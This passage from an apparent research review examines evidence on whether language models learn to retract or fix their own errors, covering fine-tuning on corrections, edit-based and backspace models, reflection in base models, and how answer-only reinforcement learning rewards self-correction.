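In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already reported a similar gap. They fine-tuned Gemini models on wrong answers paired with right ones, then had the models answer a question, review the answer and answer again.

Fine-tuning raised the share of faulty programs by another model, PaLM 2, that Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired from 47.3% to 59.8%. It did not help Gemini repair its own programs. Before fine-tuning, a second attempt raised the share of Gemini's programs that worked from 53.7% to 56.7%. After fine-tuning, a second attempt lowered that share from 56.1% to 54.3%.

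Fine-tuning made Gemini 1.5 Flash more cautious about changing its answers to mathematics problems but barely better at correcting them. The share of answers it changed from wrong to right rose from 4.6% to 5.4%, while the share it changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 3.6%. When the training data also included examples in which the first and revised answers were both right, the model corrected no wrong answers.

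Kumar and colleagues also tracked the model during training. It got steadily better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones, because training had changed which mistakes it made. Even a model's own errors can therefore become outdated as training examples.

Tsui reported successful fine-tuning on reasoning traces but tested the fine-tuned Llama only on injected errors. Wu and colleagues also got good results on injected errors, so Tsui's experiment doesn't show how well the Llama model would correct its own errors.

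A model can also learn to start corrections more often without learning to make better ones. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models' internal activity towards an unrelated topic as they wrote, such as cooking terms in an answer about organising closets. They counted how often a model broke off with words like "wait, that's not right" and started again. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic self-corrections made it start again more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to be an improvement. The researchers tried only one training recipe and warn against generalising from it.

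*Features as Rewards* (2026) comes closest to testing the kind of factual errors that Yang and Jia studied. It describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on corrections and retractions of hallucinated claims. The resulting model did better than the original, though not as well as one trained by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model correctly retracted about three times as many hallucinations as it fixed. Withdrawing a false claim doesn't require knowing the true one, so a model that can't fix its errors might still learn to admit them.

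If planted errors fall short because they don't match a model's own, the natural remedy is to train the model on its own failures. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) did this with small Qwen3 models. A model explores partial solutions, and a checking program identifies the branches that fail. Training then teaches the model to return to a point from which it can still reach a solution. The method resembles DAgger, with a program in place of the expert.

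The table compares the percentage of problems solved with this method and with training on correct solutions only. In the first task, the model must find a path through a map but can see only the next available moves.

| Task | Correct solutions only | With the model's own failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden map | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65 | 82 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48 | 66 |
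| Stacking blocks | 29 | 50 |

The gains are large, but they are not evidence that the models learned to retract. On the map, the environment reveals each dead end, so the model doesn't have to notice its own mistake. After every step back, the system also removes the failed branch from the model's input, leaving at most a short summary, so the model never has to continue from text that contains its whole error.

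In the block-stacking task, much of the benefit apparently didn't come from backtracking. The model trained on failures solved nearly 700 tasks that no other model solved, and backtracking helped with a little over 11% of those. Repeating the failed branches more often in training made the models better at choosing where to return to, but usually made them solve fewer Sudoku puzzles.

One comparison supports the idea that models need to train on errors they currently make. Beresnev and colleagues trained some models over several rounds, collecting new failures each time, and these models solved 81% or 82% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles. Fresh copies trained once on all the collected examples solved 69% or 74%. This isn't proof, because the two groups' training was also organised differently.

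A smaller study, sometimes cited in support of the same view, adds very little evidence. In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 496 logic puzzle solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, including wrong guesses and the steps that undid them. A control model learned from the same solutions with those parts removed. On 40 new puzzles, the first model backtracked twice and the control never did.

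If both models had been equally likely to backtrack, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance that both cases came from the first model. Backtracking also counted only if a special conflict marker appeared. The control's training text did not contain that marker, so the control could hardly have scored above zero. Dixit and colleagues don't report whether backtracking led to more correct answers. In their published example, the model sets a variable to false because the first constraint requires it, finds that this breaks the second constraint and changes the variable to true. The change appears to break the first constraint instead. Dixit and colleagues describe the study as a demonstration that the method is feasible.

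### Retry data at full scale

Ye and colleagues recommend including errors and corrections in pretraining data, but no one seems to have published a test of this on a large general-purpose model with everything else held equal. The closest work adds many kinds of reasoning at once.

For the midtraining of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues created exercises such as debugging a program or working back from an answer to the original problem. They added notes on common pitfalls and ways to check the result. Debugging gives a model practice at fixing someone else's errors, and working back from an answer involves no error. The team reports the effect of including instructions and reasoning examples in the mix, which doesn't isolate the effect of corrections.

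*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) is closer to a controlled experiment. It compares four models, one pretrained without added reasoning data and three with different selections of it. The selections differ in size, quality and variety, but not in whether they contain retractions.

Researchers could also do the opposite and remove retractions from data that already has them. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, tried something like this by cutting self-reflection that contained phrases such as "wait" and "but wait". It concluded that self-reflection and long reasoning are both essential. But the cuts shortened the average example from 11,600 tokens to 300, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the retractions themselves had contributed.

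How researchers build the corrections also matters. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes two kinds of training example that recover from an error. The first kind returns to a promising earlier step and continues from there, while the second joins a wrong solution to a right one. The first was easier for models to learn without memorising. Simple pairs of wrong and right solutions might therefore make retry data look less useful than it is.

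A fair large-scale test could start with worked solutions written by a partly trained model. Researchers would make two versions of the training text. In one, they would keep each error and follow it with a correction that explains what went wrong. In the other, they would delete both, as a writer would when editing, and add more solutions to keep the two versions the same length. They would train a model on each version, test both models on new errors the models made themselves, including finished false statements, and count retractions separately from right answers. They would also have to collect fresh errors during training, because Kumar and colleagues found that a model's mistakes change as it learns to correct them.

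## Can a model learn to delete instead of retract?

Retry data leaves mistakes in the text so that a model can learn to retract them. Human writers usually go back and change the text instead. Researchers have tried to teach models to do the same, either by training them on records of revisions or by giving them a way to erase what they have written.

### Training on revisions

Reid and Neubig (2022) collected about 2.5 million revisions of Wikipedia articles and 2.3 million of Python programs for *Learning to Model Editing Processes*. Their model reads a text, marks which tokens to keep, delete or replace and where to insert something, and then writes the new words. It can also take in earlier edits, which made real edits easier to predict. On Wikipedia, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell from 57.3 when the model was given only the current version to 50.8 when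 it was also given two earlier edits.

But a predicted edit doesn't always correct an error. When Reid and Neubig had a model revise a sentence about Europe, it added that Spain is a member of the European Union, then changed "Spain" to "France". Both statements are true, so the edit corrected nothing. Another version of the model added some apparently invented islands, replaced most of the text with gibberish, and then restored part of it, including the islands. Wikipedia's edit history contains many cases of vandalism followed by repair, and the model had learned to produce both.

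Ordinary edits have mixed purposes too. Reid and Neubig also used 5,777 Wikipedia revisions that other researchers had sorted into ten kinds of intention, such as clarification and vandalism. One edit may correct a date while the next only smooths a sentence, so training on both doesn't specifically teach a model to focus on facts. The revision history also leaves out any mistake that an editor fixed before saving. When it does include a correction, someone other than the editor may have made the error, as on question-and-answer sites.

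Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained PEER, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about five million edits, after removing edits by bots and edits that someone later reversed. PEER, short for "plan, edit, explain, repeat", receives a passage and up to three reference documents. It writes a short plan, such as "fix grammar errors", and then rewrites the passage. The rewritten passage becomes the input for the next round.

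Schick and colleagues tested whether this helps by having PEER write introductions to 400 Wikipedia articles. A comparison model trained on the same data wrote each one in a single pass. PEER scored 40.6 on an automatic measure of faithfulness to the reference documents, and the comparison model scored 38.7. Writing in several rounds therefore seems to reduce unsupported claims slightly, but we can't tell from the scores whether PEER removed such claims or wrote fewer in the first place. The researchers also read PEER's output and still found false or unsupported statements in many cases.

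In one published example, PEER removed a false claim it had written. It was writing an article about itself when the researchers told it to "Add info on the scandal". There was no scandal, so PEER invented one about internet censorship. When it had to plan the next edit itself, it wrote "remove unsourced claim" and deleted the story. GPT-4 failed to do this with its false factors. But the researchers generated three outputs at each step and chose one by hand, so the example is weak evidence of how often PEER would do this. It also doesn't show that PEER recognised the story as false, since a claim can lack a source and still be true.

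### A writing process without mistakes

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, point out that commits record how programmers save code, which may differ from how they write it. They instead generated artificial sequences of edits from finished programs. Their method deletes a random line, uses a linter (a tool that checks code for errors) to find and delete any lines that no longer work without it, and repeats this until nothing is left. In reverse, these steps build the program from nothing. Each step only adds lines, so the training data contains no mistakes or corrections.

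Models trained on these steps still improved. A 150-million-parameter model solved 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, on a single attempt, compared with 9.1% after training on whole programs, a difference about as large as its standard error. With ten attempts per problem, the improvement was clearer, from 13.5% to 20.6%, partly because the programs were more varied. Training on edits can therefore raise a model's score without teaching it to correct anything, which is a reason for caution about PEER's small improvement.

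### A backspace key

In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave Llama-2-7B an extra action that deletes the last token. They inserted random wrong tokens into the training text and followed each with a backspace. They also changed the training objective so the model learned partly from its own generated text, with a penalty for drifting away from human text. They aimed to reduce the compounding errors that imitation can cause.

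The backspace examples did little without the new objective. On web text, a score for similarity to human writing was 0.85 after standard training, 0.84 with backspace examples, and 0.91 with both the examples and the new objective. On multiplication, accuracy was 49%, 50% and 56% respectively. On another arithmetic task, the new objective helped only slightly when the training text contained no planted errors, so the combination seems to matter.

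When the model deletes a token, the program also discards the internal results it had stored for that token. The model's input is then exactly what it was before the mistake, so it chooses again from the same probabilities. Suppose it writes a wrong token with probability q, deletes a wrong token with probability c and never deletes a right one. The probability that it ends up keeping a wrong token is:

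P(wrong) = q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

If q is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the backspace reduces errors from 50% to about 17%. If q is 0.9 and c is still 0.8, errors fall only from 90% to 64%. If the model recognises just 5% of its wrong tokens, an error rate of 50% falls only to 49%. If the program always picked the most probable token, the model would write the same wrong token again after every deletion. A backspace therefore helps most when a model is unsure what to write but can recognise an error once it has written it.

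Cundy and Ermon show four examples in which they began an arithmetic answer with wrong digits. The model deleted those digits in all four. They count three of the final answers as correct, but one of the three is 4417 and should be 4407, so only two are correct.

In another example, the researchers replaced the last token of a news story with a random one, so that the text read "A recount is not automatic, operations". The model continued with "manager Michael McLaughlin said". It had deleted other random tokens immediately, but this one happened to make sense, so the model kept it and added an official to fit. This is close to snowballing, although the researchers had inserted the word themselves.

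### Moving a cursor

A model that has only a backspace must erase everything after an earlier word to change it. Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, trained small models (100 million and 300 million parameters) to move a cursor as well. At each step, the model inserts a token, moves the cursor, deletes the token to the cursor's left or stops. A single move can cover any power of two from 1 to 512 tokens. To write "Hi, how are you?", the model might start with "how are you?", move back four tokens and insert "Hi,". The model's input is its past actions in order, and a separate program carries them out to produce the text.

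Diab made the training sequences from finished web text. In the main version, a program usually types the next token but sometimes jumps elsewhere, leaving a gap to fill later. For about 5% of tokens, it types a wrong one, immediately deletes it and types the right one. The wrong token comes from within four positions of the right one in the text. Diab left the wrong tokens out of the loss, as Ye and colleagues did in one version of their experiments with BACK.

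Diab also tried generating text in orders based on recordings of people writing. The results were about as good as text generated left to right. But Diab kept only the words in each writer's final text, so the sequences left out the mistakes the writers had deleted.

Diab tested whether the models could detect errors by inserting a token at each of 400 points, as if the model had just typed it, and measuring the probability that the model would delete next. The table shows the results for the models trained to correct themselves.

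| Planted token | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| Repeat of the token before it | 0.85–0.87 |
| Token from nearby, as in training | 0.51–0.53 |
| Random token | 0.14–0.19 |
| Plausible substitute from GPT-2 | about 0.05 |
| None (the text was correct) | about 0.04 |

The models had mostly learned to spot repetition. They deleted a nearby token about 80% of the time if it also appeared among the four tokens before it, and about 30% of the time otherwise. Plausible substitutes most resemble factual errors, since "1985" fits a sentence as well as "1987" does. Many of GPT-2's substitutes were acceptable words, so the models had no reason to delete them. But the models deleted only 7% to 9% of even the substitutes to which GPT-2 had given a probability below 1%.

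In ordinary writing, the models made one deletion for every 30 to 40 new tokens, no more often than they deleted correct tokens in the planted test. All but 15 of the 68,526 deletions removed the most recent token. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the replacement than to the deleted token in 68% to 71% of cases, but the deleted tokens were improbable to begin with, so almost any new choice would tend to score higher. Diab calls this "local clean-up" and warns against treating it as evidence of better text. The finished texts were no less repetitive than those of a model trained without deletions.

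Training on delayed corrections made the writing worse. When the training sequences left every wrong token in place until the text was complete, the output's perplexity under GPT-2 was 34.6, compared with 25.6 and 27.5 in two runs with immediate correction. These models still deleted tokens in ordinary writing, but Diab's test covered only the next action, so it couldn't measure whether they would return to an older error.

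A separate version, Reviser-Edit, starts from a finished draft and can delete words anywhere in it. In one example, it moved back 14 tokens from the end of a sentence to reword a phrase. Its training covered grammar, fluency, clarity and coherence. Other AI models wrote many of the flawed drafts it learned from, and Diab discarded any of those that differed from the final text in a number or a negation. This filter would exclude an edit that deletes "not" from "9677 is not prime".

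### Deleting compared with retracting

The table compares a retraction with the three ways of changing the text itself.

| Method | What a reader of the finished text sees | What stays in the model's input | Can it reach an error paragraphs back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction | The error and the correction | Both | Yes, at any distance |
| Backspace | Only the new text | Only the new text | Only by erasing everything since |
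| Cursor | Only the new text | The error and its deletion, as past actions | Yes, but the models almost never did |
| Rewriting in rounds | Only the new text | Only the latest version | Yes, within the passage it rewrites |

Deletion gives the reader a cleaner answer but hides the model's correction. That may not matter if the reader sees only the finished text. But many chat programs display an answer as the model writes it, and the false claim may also be in an earlier message. Someone who has already read the claim needs a retraction. Deletion also produces more edited text, so models later trained on these answers would get no more examples of retraction than published articles provide.

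After a retraction, the error stays in the model's input, and Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors makes further errors more likely. Removing the error avoids this but also removes any record that the model already tried that answer. A cursor model keeps that record, and Diab's models followed 94% of their deletions with a different token. In a retraction, the model can also explain what was wrong, which may help it avoid the same mistake later.

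None of these methods helps with an error that the model treats as true. Diab's models left about 95% of plausible substitutes in place, and the chat models that Yang and Jia tested seemed to believe most of their wrong answers. An eraser might still help with errors a model detects, because the model could fix them without writing a phrase like "Sorry, that was wrong", which edited text may have made improbable. Nobody seems to have tested this on factual claims by a large model.

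It is also unclear how well deletion would work on a factual error that a model notices several paragraphs later. A retraction takes a sentence or two, such as "I said earlier that 9677 is not prime. That was wrong, and so are the factors I gave." A model with only a backspace would have to delete perhaps 300 tokens, many of them correct, and write them again. PEER can change a sentence in place, but it rewrites the whole passage each time and can't handle a long document in full.

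Changing the false sentence is not enough if later sentences depend on it. If a model went back and deleted "not", its answer would state that 9677 is prime and then give two factors for it. The linter that Piterbarg and colleagues used can find the lines of a program that stop working when another line is deleted. For prose, the model would have to find the dependent claims itself.

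## Could models correct themselves before reinforcement learning?

The edited-text hypothesis predicts that base models seldom retract their errors unprompted. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it had trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, began to re-examine its work during that training. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". Other researchers then found that many base models already re-examined their work, though not often and not very well.

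### Wrong reasoning followed by "Wait,"

The largest test is in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, a paper by the company Essential AI. It covers 40 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through pretraining. The checkpoints come from the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and were trained on between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens.

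The researchers gave each checkpoint a question and some wrong reasoning, added "Wait," and let it continue. The reasoning contained injected errors, mostly written by another model, in one condition and was the checkpoint's own failed attempt at the question in the other. The questions came from six sets: two versions of the GSM8K word problems, two sets about what short programs do, one of trivia and one of mixed reasoning puzzles.

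In one problem, a man pays $80 for a car radiator and $150 to have it fitted. The solution contained an injected error that gave the total as $80. After "Wait,", a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint from about a tenth of the way through pretraining wrote that it had forgotten the cost of the mechanic and corrected the total to $230.

Six tasks and 40 checkpoints make 240 pairs. In 231 of them, the checkpoint recovered from an injected error at least once, and in 154 it recovered at least once from an error of its own. This is a very lenient standard. One set of word problems has 9,070 solutions with injected errors, and one right answer among them was enough. Any right answer counted, including a lucky guess from a model that never mentioned a mistake. Seven of the 27 kinds of reasoning puzzle have only two possible answers, so a model that picked one at random would often "recover". The paper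 describes the 154 pairs as 64.2% of "task attempts", but the models corrected a much smaller share of their individual errors than that may suggest.

The difference between 231 and 154 doesn't support the prediction that models correct other people's errors more readily than their own, because nothing in the prompt indicated that someone else had written the injected errors. The models' own errors were also harder to correct, because the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong, so that they could compare checkpoints on the same questions. For the largest model, this left 50 questions from one version of GSM8K.

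### What the hint contributed

More pretraining helped the models recover from injected errors. Across the six tasks, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the computation used for pretraining averaged 0.76, where 1 would be a perfectly steady rise. With more pretraining, the models also pointed out errors more often.

When the models faced their own errors on GSM8K, the correlation with pretraining was 0.75 for how often they wrote that something was wrong, but only 0.26 for how often they reached the right answer. A correlation measures how steady a rise is, not how large, so these figures don't show how many errors the best checkpoints fixed. They do suggest that models learn to say that something is wrong before they learn to fix it.

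To find out what "Wait," added, the researchers compared three endings on the cleaned-up version of GSM8K. They added nothing, "Wait," or "Wait, I made a mistake". With nothing added, the models still solved some problems, and solved more of them as pretraining went on, but they mostly did so without mentioning the error. The explicit admission raised accuracy a great deal. The results for "Wait," fell in between and closely fitted a simple formula:

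accuracy with "Wait," = e × A + (1 − e) × B

Here e is how often the model goes on to point out an error, A is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and B is how often it gets the right answer without mentioning an error when nothing is added. If e were 40%, A 60% and B 10%, accuracy with "Wait," would be 30%.

So "Wait," seems to help only when it leads the model to write that something is wrong. Once the text says so, a base model can often act on it. One would expect this from a model that has read enough retractions to continue one but too few to start one often. But as in Tsui's benchmark, every solution contained an error, so the hint that something was wrong was always true.

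They also found that after misleading reasoning, the wrong answer that followed from it was easier for the models to predict than the right one. This preference weakened as pretraining went on and nearly vanished in some checkpoints of the largest model, but it never reversed. This is direct evidence that base models tend to continue an error consistently before assistant training, although the errors tested were injected.

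Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each answer pointed out an error. Human annotators agreed with at least 95% of the cases it flagged, but it missed between a quarter and two fifths of the cases they found. Not every flagged answer corrected an error. One injected solution contained the false claim that a program removes the last character of its output. After "Wait,", a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint wrote that the function was "not correct, because it should remove the last character". The paper lists this as an example of reflection, but the model was faulting the program for not matching the false claim, which is closer to snowballing than to retraction.

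### When nobody adds a hint

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured how often a model reflects without being prompted to. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 and searched its answers for phrases such as "wait", "recheck", "reconsider" and "try again". About 0.6% of the answers, or three out of 500, contained one. In a separate measurement, the model solved only 27.5% of these problems, which implies about 360 wrong answers. Even if all three answers containing such a phrase were wrong, the model reconsidered fewer than 1% of its wrong answers in words that the search could find.

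Even those few may not all be retractions. In the example Zhu and colleagues publish, the model tries to find the first term of a sequence and writes "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences" as the eighth step of a numbered list. Its final answer is 2, but the right answer is 504.

They then took reasoning from a version of the same model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a reasoning model's output. They cut it off just before the word "Wait" and had the base model continue it. The base model now wrote a reflection in 18.6% of cases, while the fine-tuned model wrote one in nearly all of its own answers.

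This fits the idea that a model infers what kind of writer it is continuing. The inserted text reads like someone thinking aloud ("Okay, so I need to convert..."), and such a person is more likely to change course than someone writing up a finished solution. But the inserted text also ended where a reasoning model had stopped to check, which may have been after a doubtful step. Cutting the same text at other points would help separate the effect of the style from the effect of a doubtful step.

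In a wider search, reported in *There May not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and drew eight answers to each at ten different temperatures. They checked by hand which phrases suggested reflection, and left out "wait" because it often appeared in rambling text with no reconsideration. Models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families all wrote phrases such as "let's try again" or "recheck". They found none in Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Reflection was more common at higher temperatures, as one would expect if models can write such phrases but usually assign them low probability.

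A follow-up paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had made R1-Zero, and found that it reflected too. In the middle of a question about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula. The paper also found that Llama models often wrote "think again", so the earlier failure to find reflection in them may have depended partly on which phrases the researchers looked for. Keywords can also match text that isn't reflection. For example, one solution included "and check again" only as part of an instruction to increase a number and continue a search.

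In these counts, base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, rarely retracted anything, so assistant training can't be the only reason chat models seldom do. It may still make retractions less frequent.

### Did the reflection improve the answers?

Liu and colleagues sorted reflections by a Qwen2.5 base model into four kinds. Some confirmed a right answer, and some corrected a wrong one. Others replaced a right answer with a wrong one, as when the model found that x = 12 and then changed it to 4. In the fourth kind, the model kept reflecting without reaching an answer. In the smallest Qwen2.5-Math model, most phrases that signalled reflection appeared in wrong answers.

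This doesn't prove that reflecting did harm. That model got only 33% of the problems right on a similar test with the same prompt format, so most of its phrases of any kind would appear in wrong answers. It may also have reflected more on problems it found hard. Testing for a benefit requires comparing answers to the same question with and without reflection. Liu and colleagues did this only for R1-Zero, after reinforcement learning, and on nearly half of the questions the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

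In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) added "Wait" whenever their model tried to stop thinking, so that it had to continue. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two problems. People often cite this result as evidence that adding "Wait" improves reasoning. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found that adding "Wait" more times had inconsistent effects. Accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth.

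Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by fine-tuning a chat model on 1,000 examples of long reasoning, so it was not a base model either. When Zhu and colleagues tried the same trick on base models, accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 27.5% to 29.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 44.8% to 46.0% for the 7-billion version. Scores varied by about as much between runs.

Adding "Wait," helped much more in the Essential AI researchers' experiments, probably because every solution they used was wrong and many of the errors were in problems the models could otherwise solve. When a base model has just given its own best answer, adding "Wait," gives it no information about whether that answer is right.

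### A signal that base models don't act on

Some researchers have looked inside base models for the beginnings of self-correction. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning examples. They had the fine-tuned model write 300 pieces of reasoning and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. Then they ran the base model over the same text and recorded its internal activity about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They subtracted the model's average activity to get a direction associated with upcoming backtracking.

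When they pushed the fine-tuned model's activity in this direction, the model wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The direction worked about as well as one taken from the fine-tuned model. Pushing the base model's activity in either of these directions never made it backtrack.

So the base model already represented something that the fine-tuned model had learned to use as a cue for changing course. It could be uncertainty, or a sense that the current approach is going badly, but Ward and colleagues don't claim to know which. They showed that the direction does more than make the word "wait" more probable. If the direction reflects doubt, the base model resembles the chat model in which Yang and Jia's probe could distinguish right answers from wrong ones even though the text showed no sign of a problem.

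The evidence comes from one pair of models. The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it was often active where no backtracking followed, and backtracking sometimes happened without it. Adding random noise to the fine-tuned model also made it write "Wait" more often, though the direction had a much larger effect.

Zhu and colleagues had more success with Qwen2.5. They calculated a similar direction and strengthened it as the base models wrote. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.8% to 56.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 27.5% to 36.9% for the smaller one. They report accuracy and answer length for this experiment but not how often the models reflected, so the rise in reflection from 0.6% to 18.6% applies only to the inserted reasoning. The larger model's answers became about twice as long. Without a comparison with random directions of the same strength, we can't tell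 whether its accuracy rose because it reconsidered its steps or because it wrote more of them. The larger model's accuracy fell slightly on a set of difficult science questions.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) offers a possible reason why the two results differ. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues let a base model write the text but pushed it towards a particular kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result, at moments that a trained reasoning model selected. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models when the reasoning model had learned through reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. The Llama model that Ward and colleagues studied had learned by imitation, so it may have learned ways of backtracking that its base model lacked.

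The 76% does not measure how much self-correction base models already possess. Venhoff and colleagues trained the pushes to reproduce the reasoning model's next words and used that model to decide when to apply them, so both the pushes and their timing carried information that the base model lacked. The figure also covers several kinds of step, of which backtracking is only one.

### Had these models already read reasoning traces?

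Recent training text may contain the output of reasoning models, and the base models may have learned to write "Wait, that's not right" from it. If they did, none of this is evidence about human writing.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted the word "wait" in many open models' answers to the MATH-500 problems at different stages of training. The table gives some of their results for models that had not yet been post-trained.

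| Base model | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.16 |
| Olmo 3 7B, before midtraining | 0.04 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after midtraining | 4.03 |
| Qwen3.5, four sizes | 0.93–1.96 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.18 |
| MiMo-7B | 4.95 |

Olmo 3 is the clearest case. It used the word "wait" about once in 25,000 tokens before midtraining, which included reasoning traces, and about once in 250 afterwards. When Kou and colleagues gave the finished base model partial solutions, it wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47% of cases if the solution contained an injected error and in 20% if it did not. Anyone who tested only this base model might conclude that web text teaches models to catch mistakes.

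The comparison has three weaknesses. Before midtraining, Olmo 3 solved about 0.1% of the problems, so it rarely wrote solutions that it could have stopped to correct. Midtraining also added a lot besides reasoning traces. Finally, counting "wait" misses models that use different words when they reconsider, as the Qwen2.5 models did with "recheck" and "try again".

Among the studies in this section, the confound is least serious for Essential AI's checkpoints, which all came from the first stage of Olmo 2's pretraining, before its developers added their specially prepared data. Most of the text in that stage came from DCLM, whose builders used web pages crawled before 2023, when no reasoning models existed. DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math are also safe from the confound, since both came out in the first half of 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

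Qwen2.5 is harder to judge. It appeared in September 2024, too early to have been trained on many reasoning traces, and it almost never wrote "wait". But Liu and colleagues noticed that its base models answered every question even without a prompt format that asked for an answer, and the mathematical versions scored best without one. They suspect the developers pretrained those versions on questions joined to answers written by chat models. If so, phrases like "let's verify the steps again" may have come from those answers rather than from people. This uncertainty also affects the 0.6% figure and the experiments that changed Qwen2.5's internal activity.

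DeepSeek was already building its own reasoning models when it released DeepSeek-V3-Base in December 2024. The company has not published the model's training text, which could have included reasoning traces. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and is very unlikely to have learned from such traces. Researchers also found the least reflection in Llama 3.1, and Ward and colleagues found a signal in it that did not lead to reflection.

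## Why did reinforcement learning make self-correction common?

Base models occasionally wrote "let's try again", but reasoning models, which began to appear in September 2024, write such phrases routinely. Their developers attributed this to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. That training favours retraction in ways that imitation does not, but it seems to work best on a model that already corrects itself sometimes.

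### What OpenAI and DeepSeek reported

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, the first of these models. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) states that through reinforcement learning, o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try a different approach when one isn't working. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not report how often either model corrected itself, so these results show that o1 was better at mathematics but not that it corrected itself more.

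DeepSeek published far more about R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model from DeepSeek-V3-Base without first showing it example answers. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the answers grew steadily longer.

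The preprint version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports counts of ten reflective words that three experts chose, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "wrong". The total rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000 of 10,400, a sudden increase that DeepSeek calls an "aha moment".

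The counts are weaker evidence of self-correction than they may seem, because the list includes "but" and "however", which appear in any long text, and longer answers contain more of every word. At step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, after which both length and accuracy jumped. That change may partly explain the late rise in "wait".

DeepSeek's published example of an "aha moment" doesn't clearly show a correction either. While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, R1-Zero squares both sides twice, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. Its first step is then to square both sides again. The model restarts its work, but the algebra DeepSeek printed before the interruption contains no error to correct.

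### How a reward for the answer reaches a retraction

In reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, a model has to continue from its own errors. The reward then determines which continuations become more likely.

DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of attempts at each question (16 for R1-Zero), and a program gives each attempt a reward r. The method compares each reward with the rest of the group to get a number called the advantage:

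advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every token in the attempt has the same advantage, because the program checks only whether the final answer is right.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to decide whether 9677 is prime, and two are right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. A right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The table shows an invented group like this.

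| What the model writes | Attempts | Final answer | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "13 × 745 = 9677", then defends it | 4 | Not prime | −0.58 |
| "13 × 745 = 9677. Wait, that's 9685", then keeps checking | 1 | Prime | +1.73 |
| A different mistake | 2 | Not prime | −0.58 |
| No mistake | 1 | Prime | +1.73 |

A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward for a correct final answer whether the model made and retracted a mistake along the way or made none. Preference training would probably favour the attempt with no mistake.

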